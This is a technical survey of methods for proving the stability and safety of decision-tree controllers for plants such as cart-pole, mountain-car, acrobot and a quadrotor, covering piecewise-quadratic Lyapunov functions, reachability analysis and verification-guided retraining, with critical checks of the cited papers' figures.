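x′ = −0.3x if x ≤ 0, and x′ = −2x if x > 0.

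From 1 the state moves to −2, 0.6, −1.2 and 0.36. It converges because every step that doubles its magnitude is followed by one that multiplies it by 0.3. V = x² does not prove this, because it quadruples at every step from a positive state. A function with a different quadratic on each side of zero does, with V = x² for x > 0 and V = 0.2x² for x ≤ 0. From a positive x, the next value of V is 0.2·(2x)² = 0.8x², which is less than x². From a negative x, it is (0.3x)² = 0.09x², which is less than 0.2x². Any factor between 0.09 and 0.25 could replace 0.2.

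In general, let the closed loop be s′ = Aᵢs + bᵢ in cell i, and give each cell its own quadratic function qᵢ. For some small ε > 0, the conditions are

- qᵢ(s) ≥ ε‖s‖² for all s in cell i,
- qⱼ(Aᵢs + bᵢ) ≤ qᵢ(s) − ε‖s‖² for all s in cell i whose successor is in cell j.

The second condition applies to every pair of cells where the system can step from one to the other, so a tree with L leaves has at most L² of these conditions. Each quadratic inequality has to hold only on a polyhedron. If g₁(s) ≥ 0 and g₂(s) ≥ 0 are two of the tests that define the polyhedron, the product g₁(s)g₂(s) is non-negative there. The solver can therefore subtract non-negative multiples of such products from the quadratic and require the remainder to be non-negative everywhere. This gives linear matrix inequalities, which semidefinite programming can solve. Johansson and Rantzer (1998) introduced this formulation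 as a convex optimisation problem in *Computation of piecewise quadratic Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems*. In continuous time, V must also not jump upwards when a trajectory crosses between cells.

Failing to find a Lyapunov function does not prove that the system is unstable. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) notes that no algorithm can decide for every piecewise-affine system whether all trajectories converge. Its method searches instead for a weaker piecewise-quadratic function whose level set is invariant. *Overapproximating the Reachable Values Set of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2015) uses such functions to enclose all reachable states. These weaker functions suit trees with constant leaves, because such trees cannot make the state of an unstable plant converge.

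Another option is to keep V = x² and require it to fall over several steps rather than at every step. In the example above, two steps always multiply x by 0.6 and V by 0.36. *A Piecewise Learning Framework for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2022) combines this idea with piecewise-quadratic functions for a plant learned from data.

### Stability of learned trees since VIPER

No piecewise-quadratic proof for a learned decision tree appears to have been published as of October 2026. VIPER's cart-pole tree would be an easy first case, since its linearised closed loop has only two cells and at most four kinds of step between them. The closest work trains trees to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead by optimisation, applies the first action and then replans.

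Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, trains a tree with nonlinear formulas at its leaves to control the concentration x in a chemical reactor. Mitrai notes that such formulas make it possible to study convergence, and evaluates the tree in simulation. Because there is only one state variable, stability can also be checked by hand from the published coefficients. In the leaf for x between 0.48 and 0.62, the closed loop has an equilibrium at about 0.6003, very close to the target of 0.6. In the controller's own model, which uses time steps of 0.5, small deviations from this equilibrium shrink by a factor of about 27 per step. If the reactor's differential equation is used instead, with the flow held constant over each step, the factor is about 2. The closed loop is therefore locally stable at this equilibrium.

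Constant leaves would also work for this reactor, because it is stable by itself and a constant inflow of 54 around the target makes the concentration converge to 0.6.

Ren, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees*, prove more, but under a condition. For a linear plant with limits on states and actions, the MPC action is a continuous, piecewise-affine function of the state. A finite tree with slanted tests and linear leaves can therefore represent it exactly. Ren and colleagues train such trees on a grid of states and treat any remaining error as a disturbance. Their Lyapunov function V is the optimal cost that MPC computes, which satisfies

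V(s′) ≤ V(s) − c₁‖s‖² + σ(error),

where c₁ is a positive constant and σ an increasing function that is zero at zero. If the error stays below some limit, the state ends up within a distance of the target that depends on the error. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability. With a persistent error it amounts to practical stability.

The error itself has the bound

error ≤ δ + J + (K_T + K_M)·√n·h/2.

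Here δ is the largest error at a grid point, J the largest jump between neighbouring leaves, K_T and K_M the steepest slopes of the tree and of MPC, n the number of state variables and h the grid spacing. A finer grid reduces only the last term. The derivation also assumes that at most one leaf boundary lies between a state and its nearest grid point, which can fail if leaves are thin.

Ren and colleagues do not check whether their trees meet the condition. They report root-mean-square errors, which do not limit the largest error, and do not compute the limit that the theorem requires. For a plant with two state variables this hardly matters, because the tree reproduces the three regions of the MPC law almost perfectly. For a plant with four, the exact law has 58,227 regions and the tree has at most 256 leaves. The tree's typical error on test states is 0.018, or 9 per cent of the largest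 allowed action. In simulation it performs only 0.46 per cent worse than MPC, but the theorem may not apply to it. The stated grid of 100,000 points with a spacing of 0.02 would also span only about 0.36 in each variable, and the bound does not hold outside the grid.

Checking the Lyapunov condition directly would avoid the error bound. Schwan and colleagues do this for neural networks that imitate MPC, using mixed-integer programs to test whether V decreases. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) also searches for V. A learner proposes a function that decreases on sample states, and a mixed-integer program either confirms it or returns a state where it fails. The learner adds that state to its samples and proposes a new function. After finitely many rounds, the method either finds a valid function or shows that the chosen family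 contains none. The method only requires the closed loop to be piecewise affine, so it applies to a tree with linear leaves on a piecewise-affine plant, and the MILP encoding of the previous section supplies the constraints.

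## Following sets of states through the tree

Reachability analysis takes the whole set of starting states and computes, one control period at a time, which states the closed loop can be in. A Lyapunov function, by contrast, proves where trajectories end up without computing them. Schilling and colleagues published the first reachability algorithm for decision trees that control a plant in continuous time.

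### One control period

The algorithm keeps a queue of sets, each with a time. At first the queue holds only the starting set S₀ at time 0. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a set X and its time t from the queue. If t has reached the horizon, drop X and take the next one.
2. Pass X down the tree. At a test sᵢ ≤ c, compare c with the smallest and largest value of sᵢ in X. If every state in X passes the test, X goes left, and if none does, X goes right. Otherwise cut X along sᵢ = c and send each piece down its own branch.
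3. Every piece that arrives at a leaf now has a single action. Hold this action for one control period τ and compute two sets: Y, which contains all states that occur between t and t + τ, and Z, which contains the states at t + τ.
4. Add Y to the result, and put Z in the queue with time t + τ.

Together, the Y sets contain every state the closed loop can visit up to the horizon. If none of them intersects the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the horizon. For a reach-avoid property, the sets at the horizon must also lie inside the goal. This test assumes that a trajectory stays in the goal once it arrives.

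The five-node cart-pole tree shows how the cuts work. Take Gymnasium's starting box, where θ and ω lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The test θ ≤ −0.014 cuts the box in two. The left piece gets a push to the left. The right piece moves on to the test ω ≤ −0.201, which none of its states passes, so it stays whole and gets a push to the right. With the corrected equations from the first section, the pieces cover roughly these ranges 0.02 seconds later:

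| Push | θ | ω |
|---|---|---|
| left | −0.048 to −0.010 | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| right | −0.018 to 0.048 | −0.35 to −0.23 |

The threshold θ = −0.014 now runs through both pieces, but only the piece in the upper row needs another cut. All states in the other piece have ω ≤ −0.201, so they get a push to the left on either side of the threshold. Schilling and colleagues skip the cut whenever all the leaves that a set reaches have the same action. This matters because cuts are the main source of error in their method.

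### Why a "safe" verdict is correct

Soundness requires that, for each action, the pieces with that action contain every state in X to which the tree assigns it. It also requires that, for each piece, Y and Z contain every state reachable from it during the period and at its end.

If the true state at a reading lies in a set in the queue, the condition on the tree guarantees that it also lies in a piece with the correct action. The condition on the plant then guarantees that its path over the next period lies in Y and that its state at the next reading lies in Z, which joins the queue. Every trajectory starts in S₀, so the argument covers all of them up to the horizon. It still holds if the pieces overlap or are larger than necessary. If both steps are exact, the computed set equals the reachable set.

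An alarm is less informative because it may be false and, unlike an SMT solver's counterexample, doesn't include a failing run. Schilling and colleagues suggest also computing under-approximations. These contain only states that the system reaches, so they could be used to prove a tree unsafe. They also prove that the reach-avoid problem is undecidable for unlimited time, so no algorithm can solve every case.

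### Between two readings

The SMT and MILP encodings in the earlier sections constrain the states only at the readings. The set Y also covers the states between readings, which matters for systems such as the quadrotor. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) limits the quadrotor's pitch and roll to 0.1 radians either way, which allows a horizontal acceleration of up to 9.81 · tan 0.1 ≈ 0.98 m/s² during each 0.2-second control period.

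Suppose the quadrotor is 3 mm inside the corridor's edge, drifting towards it at 0.098 m/s, and brakes at full strength. At the next reading it is again 3 mm inside the edge, now moving away. Halfway between the two readings, however, it was 4.9 mm further out, almost 2 mm outside the corridor.

Under a constant acceleration a, a position between two readings can exceed the larger of them by at most |a|τ²/8. A discrete-time proof for this quadrotor would therefore also cover the time between readings if it moved each limit inwards by that amount, which is 4.9 mm along each horizontal axis and 10 mm vertically. Other plants need their own bounds. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach for linear plants as first discretising time and then propagating sets. The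 paper's own algorithm uses the largest time step that still lets it prove safety, so it takes small steps only where the system comes close to the unsafe set.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

A program needs a finite description of each set. The plant's dynamics rotate, stretch and bend the sets, while the tree cuts them parallel to the axes, and few descriptions handle both operations well.

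A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Cutting a box at a threshold splits it exactly into two smaller boxes. König and colleagues verify trees with boxes or zonotopes, and can check a box against a property in constant time. They also store each set together with the actions that led to it.

Boxes approximate sets of states poorly when the plant mixes the variables. Suppose a plant rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step. A square becomes a tilted square of the same size, but the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger box, and the box around the result is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Numerical analysts call this growth the wrapping effect. It also affects real plants, since any undamped oscillation moves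 the state around an equilibrium in much the same way.

A zonotope is a set of the form

{c + Gξ : |ξᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i},

with a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are called generators. An affine step s′ = Ws + b changes c to Wc + b and G to WG, as *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also uses for the layers of a neural network. The result is exact, so eight rotations give back the original square. If the plant has a bounded disturbance or linearisation error, the program adds a set of possible errors at each step, as in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a study of drone control.

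Cutting a zonotope can produce pieces that are not zonotopes. For example, cutting the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 at x = 0 gives two triangles. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so one that encloses a triangle must also include points outside it. The smallest such zonotope has twice the triangle's area, which is the area of the whole diamond. König and colleagues accept this loss of precision and enclose each piece in a new zonotope.

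Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the error. In their example, the polynomial is x² − x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and the error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomial takes values from 0.75 to 3, so the model represents the interval [0.25, 3.5]. To follow a plant, they compute a Taylor model that also depends on time. Substituting the interval [0, τ] for time gives Y, and substituting τ gives Z. Polynomials can curve, so a Taylor model fits the reachable set of a nonlinear plant much better than a box or a zonotope.

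Cutting a Taylor model exactly is difficult, so Schilling and colleagues put a box around it and cut the box. This discards any relation between the variables. Suppose x and y are always equal and range from −1 to 1. The true set is a diagonal line, but its box is a square. The half of the square with x ≤ 0 contains the point (−1, 1), which is not on the line. These errors accumulate if the sets cross thresholds often. Dividing S₀ into smaller sets helps, because a small set is more likely to cross a threshold as a whole and need no cut.

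Hybrid zonotopes avoid both kinds of error for affine plants. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021), by Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, adds N binary variables to the set description, so one hybrid zonotope can represent a union of up to 2ᴺ convex pieces. Affine steps and cuts are both exact, and the description grows linearly while the number of pieces may grow exponentially. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) applies them to neural controllers. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) uses them to follow a spacecraft under a piecewise-affine control law without approximation. A tree with constant leaves on an affine plant would fit the same scheme. Checking the final set is still computationally demanding, because it requires searching over the binary variables, much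 as a MILP solver does.

### From a finite run to unlimited time

If the algorithm stops finding new states, the proof holds forever. The one-dimensional plant x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with the tree "if x ≤ 0 then u = +1, else u = −1" shows how this happens. Intervals are exact here, for the plant as well as for the cuts. From S₀ = [0.4, 0.5] the algorithm computes

| Step | States at this step (rounded) |
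|---|---|
| 0 | [0.4, 0.5] |
| 1 | [0.34, 0.45] |
| 2 | [0.274, 0.395] |
| 3 | [0.201, 0.335] |
| 4 | [0.122, 0.268] |
| 5 | [0.034, 0.195] |
| 6 | [−0.063, 0.114] |
| 7 | (−0.1, 0.026] and [0.031, 0.1] |
| 8 | (−0.1, −0.072] and (−0.01, 0.1] |

Up to step 5 every state is positive, so nothing needs cutting. The interval at step 6 contains 0, so the algorithm cuts it there, and the two pieces move in opposite directions. At step 7, the piece [0.031, 0.1] lies inside the interval from step 6, so the algorithm has already followed all of its states and drops it. The other piece reaches below −0.063, which no earlier set covers, so the algorithm follows it for another step. Both of its successors at step 8 lie inside earlier sets, so the queue is now empty and the closed loop stays in (−0.1, 0.5] forever.

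This is called a fixpoint check. The union of all the sets is an invariant set, and nobody had to guess it in advance.

The check needs more care with over-approximations, because a real trajectory may enter the surplus part of an earlier set. The algorithm must therefore have followed the surplus too, which Schilling and colleagues ensure by always propagating the whole computed set. They also compare sets only at the readings, because between readings the same state can have different futures depending on the action still being applied.

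The algorithm can fail to find a fixpoint even when the system is safe. Under x′ = 0.9x, every trajectory converges to zero, but from S₀ = [0.5, 1] each new interval extends closer to zero than all earlier ones, so the check never succeeds. It succeeds after one step from the larger set S₀ = [0, 1], so enlarging the starting set can make a proof easier.

Checking whether one set lies inside a union of others is hard for Taylor models but easy for boxes. A cut always produces boxes, so Schilling and colleagues run the check only after a cut.

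### Five trees on four plants

Schilling and colleagues verified five trees on a laptop. They extracted the trees for cart-pole, mountain-car and the acrobot from neural networks with VIPER and removed redundant nodes by hand. The acrobot is a chain of two links that has to swing its free end up to a given height. For the quadrotor they trained a tree on 500 state-action pairs from the neural controller of Ivanov and colleagues. The paper gives most running times twice, and its table and its text often disagree:

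| Plant | State variables | Nodes (depth) | Longest run | Time in table | Time in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 6 | 177 (10) | 30 periods of 0.2 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 (2) | 25 periods of 0.02, then unlimited | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot | 4 | 7 (2) | 500 periods of 0.2 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot | 4 | 9 (3) | 500 periods of 0.2 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain-car | 2 | 9 (3) | 200 steps | 7 s | 16 s |

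Schilling repeats the table's figures in his slides, so the times in the text may come from an older version of the program. According to the instructions for Schilling and colleagues' published code, the script runs each verification twice because the first run includes compilation. Compilation alone hardly explains the discrepancies, which range from a second for the acrobot to five minutes for the quadrotor.

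**Cart-pole.** The limit on the pole's angle must be 0.06 radians, not 0.06 degrees as the text has it. The starting set contains angles of 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, so some starting states would violate a limit of 0.06 degrees. The appendix also gives the limit as the interval [−0.06, 0.06], in the same units as the starting set.

The limit is tight. In the linearised equations with the corrected denominator, a pole that starts at θ ≈ −0.0423 and ω = 0.05 is exactly at the threshold of −0.014 after three control periods. The tree then pushes left once more, and the pole swings over to 0.057. If the pole starts very slightly further to the right, it has just passed the threshold after three periods, so the tree pushes right and the pole peaks at only 0.0135. The algorithm therefore has to split the set between these two trajectories and keep its error below about 0.003.

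The run covers 0.5 seconds, and the fixpoint check extends the bound on the angle to unlimited time. The fixpoint exists only for θ and ω. This is enough for a claim about the pole because the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or velocity.

The cart may well leave its track. While the pole's average lean stays constant, the cart accelerates at about 9.8 times that lean. In the linearised equations, starting upright and at rest, the pole leans left by about 0.008 radians on average over the first 50 steps. If that average lean continued, the cart would pass Gymnasium's limit of 2.4 after about eight seconds, before the end of a 500-step episode.

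It is also unclear whether the proof covers Gymnasium's pole. The talk slides of Schilling and colleagues contain the same misprinted denominator as the paper, so the program may contain it too. If it does, the verified pole responds to each push a little over half as strongly as Gymnasium's. The published code should show which denominator the program uses.

The quadrotor starts at rest, with both horizontal coordinates between −0.05 and 0.05. The proof shows that it follows its reference path to the goal region within 30 control periods and never leaves the safety corridor, even between readings.

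Each of the tree's eight actions fixes the pitch, roll and thrust, so every acceleration is constant during a control period. The position is then a quadratic function of time, which a Taylor model can represent exactly. The plant is nonlinear only in the action, although Schilling and colleagues call it complex. The difficulty lies in the 177-node tree and its cuts. An SMT or MILP encoding could also represent the states at the readings exactly.

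Ivanov and colleagues had verified the neural controller from the same starting positions, proving that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its reference path in each direction for 30 steps. To keep the error small, they divided the starting set into 16 squares. Verifying each square took between 647 and 3,534 seconds, for a total of 7.5 hours. Verifying the tree did not require dividing the starting set, and the longer of its two reported times is about one-seventieth of that total.

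That ratio reflects several differences. The computers and reachability programs were different, and Ivanov and colleagues also had to follow every set through a network with two layers of 20 neurons, which their method does by turning each neuron into a differential equation. They attribute much of the computation to the network's eight discrete actions, because the program has to follow every possible sequence of actions separately. The tree has the same eight actions, so the same problem arises, but applying a comparison with a constant to a set takes much less computation than applying a neural network. The paper does not report how many sets the tree's proof had to follow.

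Verifiers for neural controllers still alternate between controller and plant in this way. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the network's output at each reading and then follows the plant with Taylor models for one control period.

**Acrobot.** Both acrobot trees bring the free end to its goal height from a tiny set of starts, all with zero velocities: a single state with joint angles −0.0005 and 0, and a square of side 0.001 around the angles −0.07 and 0. The paper's results therefore provide little evidence about other starts.

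The acrobot's tree receives the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself. The program has to apply this transformation before passing a set down the tree and undo it after a cut. The inverse printed in the paper is wrong because it computes the first link's angle twice, once from its cosine and once from its sine, and never computes the second link's angle. The cosine is also the same for an angle and its negative, so the cosine alone cannot recover the negative angles in the starting set. Both trees test only the angular velocities, which the transformation does not change, so a program could skip it, but Schilling and colleagues write that theirs applies it. If their code contains the printed formula, a cut could produce wrong sets, and the soundness argument would fail for this plant.

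The mountain-car plant has discrete time, so the algorithm computes only the sets at each step. The car reaches the hilltop within 132 steps from every starting position between −0.505 and −0.445, if it starts at rest. This interval covers 30 per cent of the usual starting range, −0.6 to −0.4. The 132 steps are about twice the longest horizon Chang and colleagues managed with a single SMT formula, though they used a different tree and different starts.

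The printed equations leave out the standard task's limits on speed and position. Ivanov and colleagues include them, with a maximum speed of 0.07 and a leftmost position of −1.2. Leaving them out doesn't matter if no trajectory reaches these limits.

### Where a general tool stalls, and an unsolved swing-up

A tree-controlled plant is a special case of a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between several differential equations. General reachability tools for hybrid automata have existed for decades, so Schilling and colleagues tested whether one of them would work for tree-controlled plants. They gave the automaton one mode for each action and a clock that allows a switch after each control period. The condition for a switch lists all the paths through the tree that lead to the new action.

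The tool, JuliaReach, stalled on every plant at the first cut. On cart-pole, it finished four of the 25 control periods in 22 seconds, then stalled in the fifth and reported numerical instability. This run must have started from a smaller set than either published starting box, because both boxes contain states on either side of θ = −0.014 and need a cut at the first reading.

The paper's specialised program also uses JuliaReach for its Taylor models, so the comparison mainly tests how each program handles the tree. The general tool has to compute when a switch can happen and explores every possible one. The specialised algorithm uses the fact that the action changes only at the readings, and at each reading it usually has to follow only one branch. The failure of one tool is weak evidence that no general method would work, but the reasons it failed would also apply to similar tools.

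The specialised algorithm also failed in a preliminary attempt by Schilling and colleagues to verify a cart-pole controller that has to swing the pole up from hanging. They do not give the reason. In their experience, the number of nodes matters less than how often a set of states lies across a threshold when the controller reads the state. A swing-up takes the pole through large angles, where the plant is strongly nonlinear, and probably needs many changes of direction. These would cause many cuts, each of which loses precision by replacing a Taylor model with a box. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar loss of precision over long horizons for neural controllers.

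Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that the control tasks they verified are simple enough not to need a decision tree. They planned to improve precision by replacing Taylor models with constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent curved sets and remain exact when a threshold cuts them.

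## Longer horizons: proofs and failures for larger cart-pole and mountain-car trees

All but one of the trees that Schilling and colleagues verified have fewer than ten nodes. König and colleagues work with trees of depth 7, which have up to 128 leaves, and try to prove them correct over 200 steps of cart-pole or mountain-car. None of their initial trees passes, so their program, VESPA, also repairs trees. It traces each failure back to earlier states, where the tree may still be able to avoid it, and retrains the tree from those states.

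### How VESPA verifies a tree

The verifier follows sets of states through the tree much like the algorithm of Schilling and colleagues, but in discrete time. It stores each set with the actions that led to it, and after every step it drops any set that lies inside another set with the same latest action.

For cart-pole the sets are boxes, which suit the many cuts that frequent switching causes. For mountain-car they are zonotopes, because position and velocity depend strongly on each other. VESPA limits each zonotope to 24 generators by enclosing the smallest ones in a box.

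Dropping a contained set saves memory without changing the verdict, because the larger set reaches every state the smaller one does. The proof does not need the condition on the latest action, since a state's future does not depend on the push that led to it. The condition presumably keeps the action records useful for tracing failures back. VESPA compares only sets from the same step, so it cannot detect when the closed loop has returned to earlier states, and its proofs always end at the horizon.

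On cart-pole, the pole and the cart must both stay within Gymnasium's limits for 200 steps. If a set first crosses a limit at step k, the tree is verified for k − 1 steps.

Mountain-car has no unsafe set. König and colleagues call a tree "safe" if it brings the car to position 0.45 within 200 steps from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4, with the car initially at rest. A tree that fails this test may still reach the goal within the 999 steps that the standard task allows.

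### Retraining from traced-back failures

The tree can learn nothing useful from a state in which the pole has already passed its limit, so VESPA takes the part of the set that violates the property and undoes the recorded actions one by one.

In a small example, the plant is x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u, and the tree has a badly placed threshold, choosing u = +1 if x ≤ 0.85 and u = −1 otherwise. The starting set is [0, 0.8], and states with x > 1 are unsafe. After one step the states fill [0.1, 0.98]. At step 2 the piece from the left leaf reaches 1.035, so the violating part is (1, 1.035]. These states result from two pushes of +1. Undoing one push gives (0.818, 0.85], and undoing both gives (0.653, 0.682]. An episode that starts in (0.818, 0.85] becomes unsafe after one step, whereas a push of −1 would keep the state below 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.818 repairs the tree.

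On cart-pole, VESPA traces back 10 steps, a value König and colleagues chose from 2, 6, 10 and 14 in a search on separate trees. On mountain-car it traces back all 200 steps, because the first few pushes largely determine whether the car arrives in time. The regions it reaches on mountain-car are therefore starting positions for which the proof failed.

During retraining, half of the episodes start in these regions, with each region equally likely regardless of its size. The other half start in the usual set, so that retraining doesn't undo what the tree could already do. After 100,000 simulated steps, the verifier checks the new tree. On cart-pole, VESPA keeps the new tree if it has at least as many verified steps as the old one, and on mountain-car, if the proof covers more of the starting positions. Otherwise, VESPA discards it and retrains the old tree with a different random seed. A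 false alarm can waste training time, but it cannot lead to a false proof, because every new tree has to pass the verifier.

### High return without safety

A high return in cart-pole does not ensure that a policy passes safety verification over a long horizon, even though the reward is 1 for every step until the first violation. König and colleagues selected three of 21 VIPER trees and three of 32 SYMPOL policies, all with an average return (total reward per episode) of at least 490 out of 500. All six pass verification at 10 steps, the horizon of VIPER's own proof. None passes at 200, and one is verified for only 27 steps.

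A tree that fails verification may still be safe, because the verifier can raise a false alarm or run out of memory. However, two of the VIPER trees are unsafe, since simulated episodes violate the limits before step 200. One of these trees, with depth 10, fails from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start, and finding one with 95 per cent probability would take about 25 million episodes. König and colleagues report no failing episode for the other four policies, so some of them may be safe.

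They also simulated the VIPER trees with lower returns. Of all 21 trees, 20 fail before step 200 from at least one start.

A low return is still informative, because an average below 500 means that at least one episode ended early. All six trees had nearly the same return, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether return ranks trees by safety in general. But the depth-10 tree shows that a high average cannot replace a proof, because no realistic number of test episodes can distinguish a failure rate of one in eight million from zero.

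### More verified steps on cart-pole, until memory runs out

To measure what the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues ran the same loop without them. In this control, the verifier still decides which trees to keep, but every episode starts in the usual box. Each method had 48 training runs of up to 11 rounds:

| | Before | VESPA | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
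| Runs that reached 200 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that exhausted memory | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |

Most of the gain doesn't depend on counterexamples, since the control also gains 21 steps. Part of that gain probably comes from selection, because neither method keeps a tree with fewer verified steps.

Counterexamples mainly make the loop faster. VESPA reaches a mean of 85 verified steps after two rounds, while the control needs ten rounds. After three rounds, VESPA is ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs that share a starting tree and seed, and behind in five. Later rounds are harder to compare because more runs hit the memory limit, after which only a lower bound is known. At the end, VESPA is ahead in 14 pairs and behind in two, and the other 32 are tied or cannot be ordered.

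The 48 runs use only 12 trained trees. König and colleagues ran each tree in a pruned and an unpruned version, which choose the same actions, with two random seeds per version. They chose only trees for which the verifier had raised an alarm before running out of memory, which excluded 13 others, so the starting mean of 63.8 is not typical of all the trees they trained.

Memory is the limit because the verifier has to store every piece of every set. A tree with 128 leaves can cut one box into as many as 128 pieces in one step, and VESPA never merges two sets into a larger one. Better trees need more memory because the longer a tree avoids a violation, the longer the verifier runs and the more sets it has to store. In the 40 VESPA runs that ran out of memory, the verifier had found no violation in the final tree by then, so those trees may or may not be safe for 200 steps.

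VESPA's return falls by 73 points. König and colleagues suggest that this happens because training episodes end at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the control also ends its episodes at step 200 and loses only 19 points. Starting half of the episodes close to a failure probably also makes the tree worse at ordinary play. VESPA's median return is still 492, so a minority of the runs account for most of the loss.

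### Complete proofs on mountain-car

The mountain-car proofs cover the full 200 steps. König and colleagues divide the range of starting positions into 16,384 intervals and verify each separately, which keeps the sets small. Before retraining, the proof succeeds for an average of 55.7 per cent of the intervals. Within five rounds, VESPA proves the property for every interval in 53 of 60 training runs, and the control does so in 46. The return rises from 84 to 92 with both methods.

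This is a clear advance on the mountain-car proof of Schilling and colleagues, which covers 30 per cent of the same range for a nine-node tree. However, König and colleagues use a different version of the task, in which the car's force varies continuously.

The evidence that counterexamples help is weaker here than on cart-pole. Of the 60 pairs, both methods succeed in 42, only VESPA in 11 and only the control in four. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12 per cent of the time. But the pairs aren't independent, since they all come from six trained trees. Almost all of the advantage is in the unpruned versions, where VESPA succeeds in 27 of 30 runs and the control in 21. In the pruned versions, VESPA succeeds in 26 and the control in 25.

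### How many alarms are false

For mountain-car, König and colleagues checked the alarms by simulation. They divided the starting range into 1,024 intervals for each of the six trees and simulated 1,024 episodes from every interval. Of the 2,737 intervals without a proof, 2,698 contain a start from which the car misses the goal, so at most 39 alarms, or 1.4 per cent, are false.

The cart-pole alarms are less reliable, even though the error in a single step is tiny. In a sample of 18,581 boxes, the median excess over the smallest possible box was at most 0.02 per cent of its width in every variable. But a box that is even slightly too large may cross a threshold. The verifier then splits off the sliver beyond the threshold and applies the opposite push to it, so the sliver moves away from the rest of the box and can cause a separate alarm.

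König and colleagues took the part of the starting set that led to the first alarm, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each of them. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the alarm had occurred, so the alarm at that step was false, although a real failure may still follow later. Cart-pole trees are therefore often safe for longer than the reported number of verified steps.

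König and colleagues argue that any false alarms are too few to matter, because the counterexamples clearly improve training. The improvement shows that the traced-back regions are useful starting points for training, but not that false alarms are few, since a start near the limit can be useful even if no episode from it fails.

Dividing the starting set might also ease the memory problem, since the verifier could process the smaller boxes one after another. This would take longer, and the median verification already takes three minutes on a data-centre processor, the Nvidia H200.

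Rounding also has a small effect. VESPA computes with 32-bit numbers and rounds every bound outwards, so rounding can enlarge a set without invalidating a proof. The pruned and unpruned versions of a tree choose the same actions but start with averages of 63.5 and 64.1 verified steps. König and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding near the thresholds, which depends on how the tree arranges its tests.

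### Nine times further than earlier work?

König and colleagues write that their cart-pole proofs reach about nine times further than prior work. They are comparing against a horizon of ten steps, which Bastani and colleagues chose and Vasic and colleagues kept. The solver finished those ten steps within seconds, so the method might have gone further. However, Chang and colleagues encoded cart-pole as a single SMT formula, and solving it stalled beyond ten steps.

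The claim leaves out the 2023 proof by Schilling and colleagues, which bounds the pole's angle for unlimited time. The three results differ in almost every respect:

| | Bastani and colleagues | Schilling and colleagues | König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | depth 7, up to 128 leaves |
| Plant | linearised, discrete time | nonlinear, continuous time | nonlinear, discrete time |
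| Starting set | ±0.05 in each variable | the same box and a second one with ω up to ±0.2 | ±0.05 in each variable |
| Limit on the angle | not stated | 0.06 radians | 0.2094 radians |
| Limit on the cart | none | none | 2.4 from the centre |
| Proved for | 10 steps | unlimited time | at least 92.7 steps on average |

The 2023 proof is stronger than VESPA's in its starting set, angle limit and duration. It covers every start that VESPA covers and more, and its angle limit is less than a third as wide. VESPA's proofs, however, cover larger trees and include the cart, which gives the problem four variables instead of two. As the previous section noted, the 2023 proof may also not have used Gymnasium's equations. "Nine times further" is therefore true of the two papers that König and colleagues cite for it, but not of all earlier proofs about cart-pole trees.

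The limit on the cart's position makes little difference over the horizons that VESPA reaches. The previous section's estimate of the cart's acceleration implies that the pole would have to lean by about 0.13 radians on average, well over half the allowed angle, for the cart to leave the track within 93 steps (1.9 seconds). Over 200 steps, an average lean of 0.027 radians is enough, so the limit starts to matter in the unproved half of the horizon.

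The five-node tree might satisfy VESPA's property for all 200 steps. From a start at rest, the average lean of about 0.008 radians estimated earlier would move the cart only about 0.6 in that time. Running VESPA's verifier on this tree would show whether the property holds and allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

### Changing single actions instead of retraining

Retraining can change a tree's behaviour anywhere, including in states where it was correct. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) instead uses the verifier's output to change only particular actions. Its controllers are circuits of small lookup tables, trained by gradient descent. They divide the state space into a fixed grid of boxes and apply one action in each, so they are piecewise-constant policies, like trees with constant leaves.

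When a set of states is about to become unsafe, the ReachECO method searches for another action that avoids this. If no action does, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation one step longer, and so on. Different failures may require different actions in the same box of the grid, so a solver chooses one action per box that meets all the requirements, preferring choices close to the original controller.

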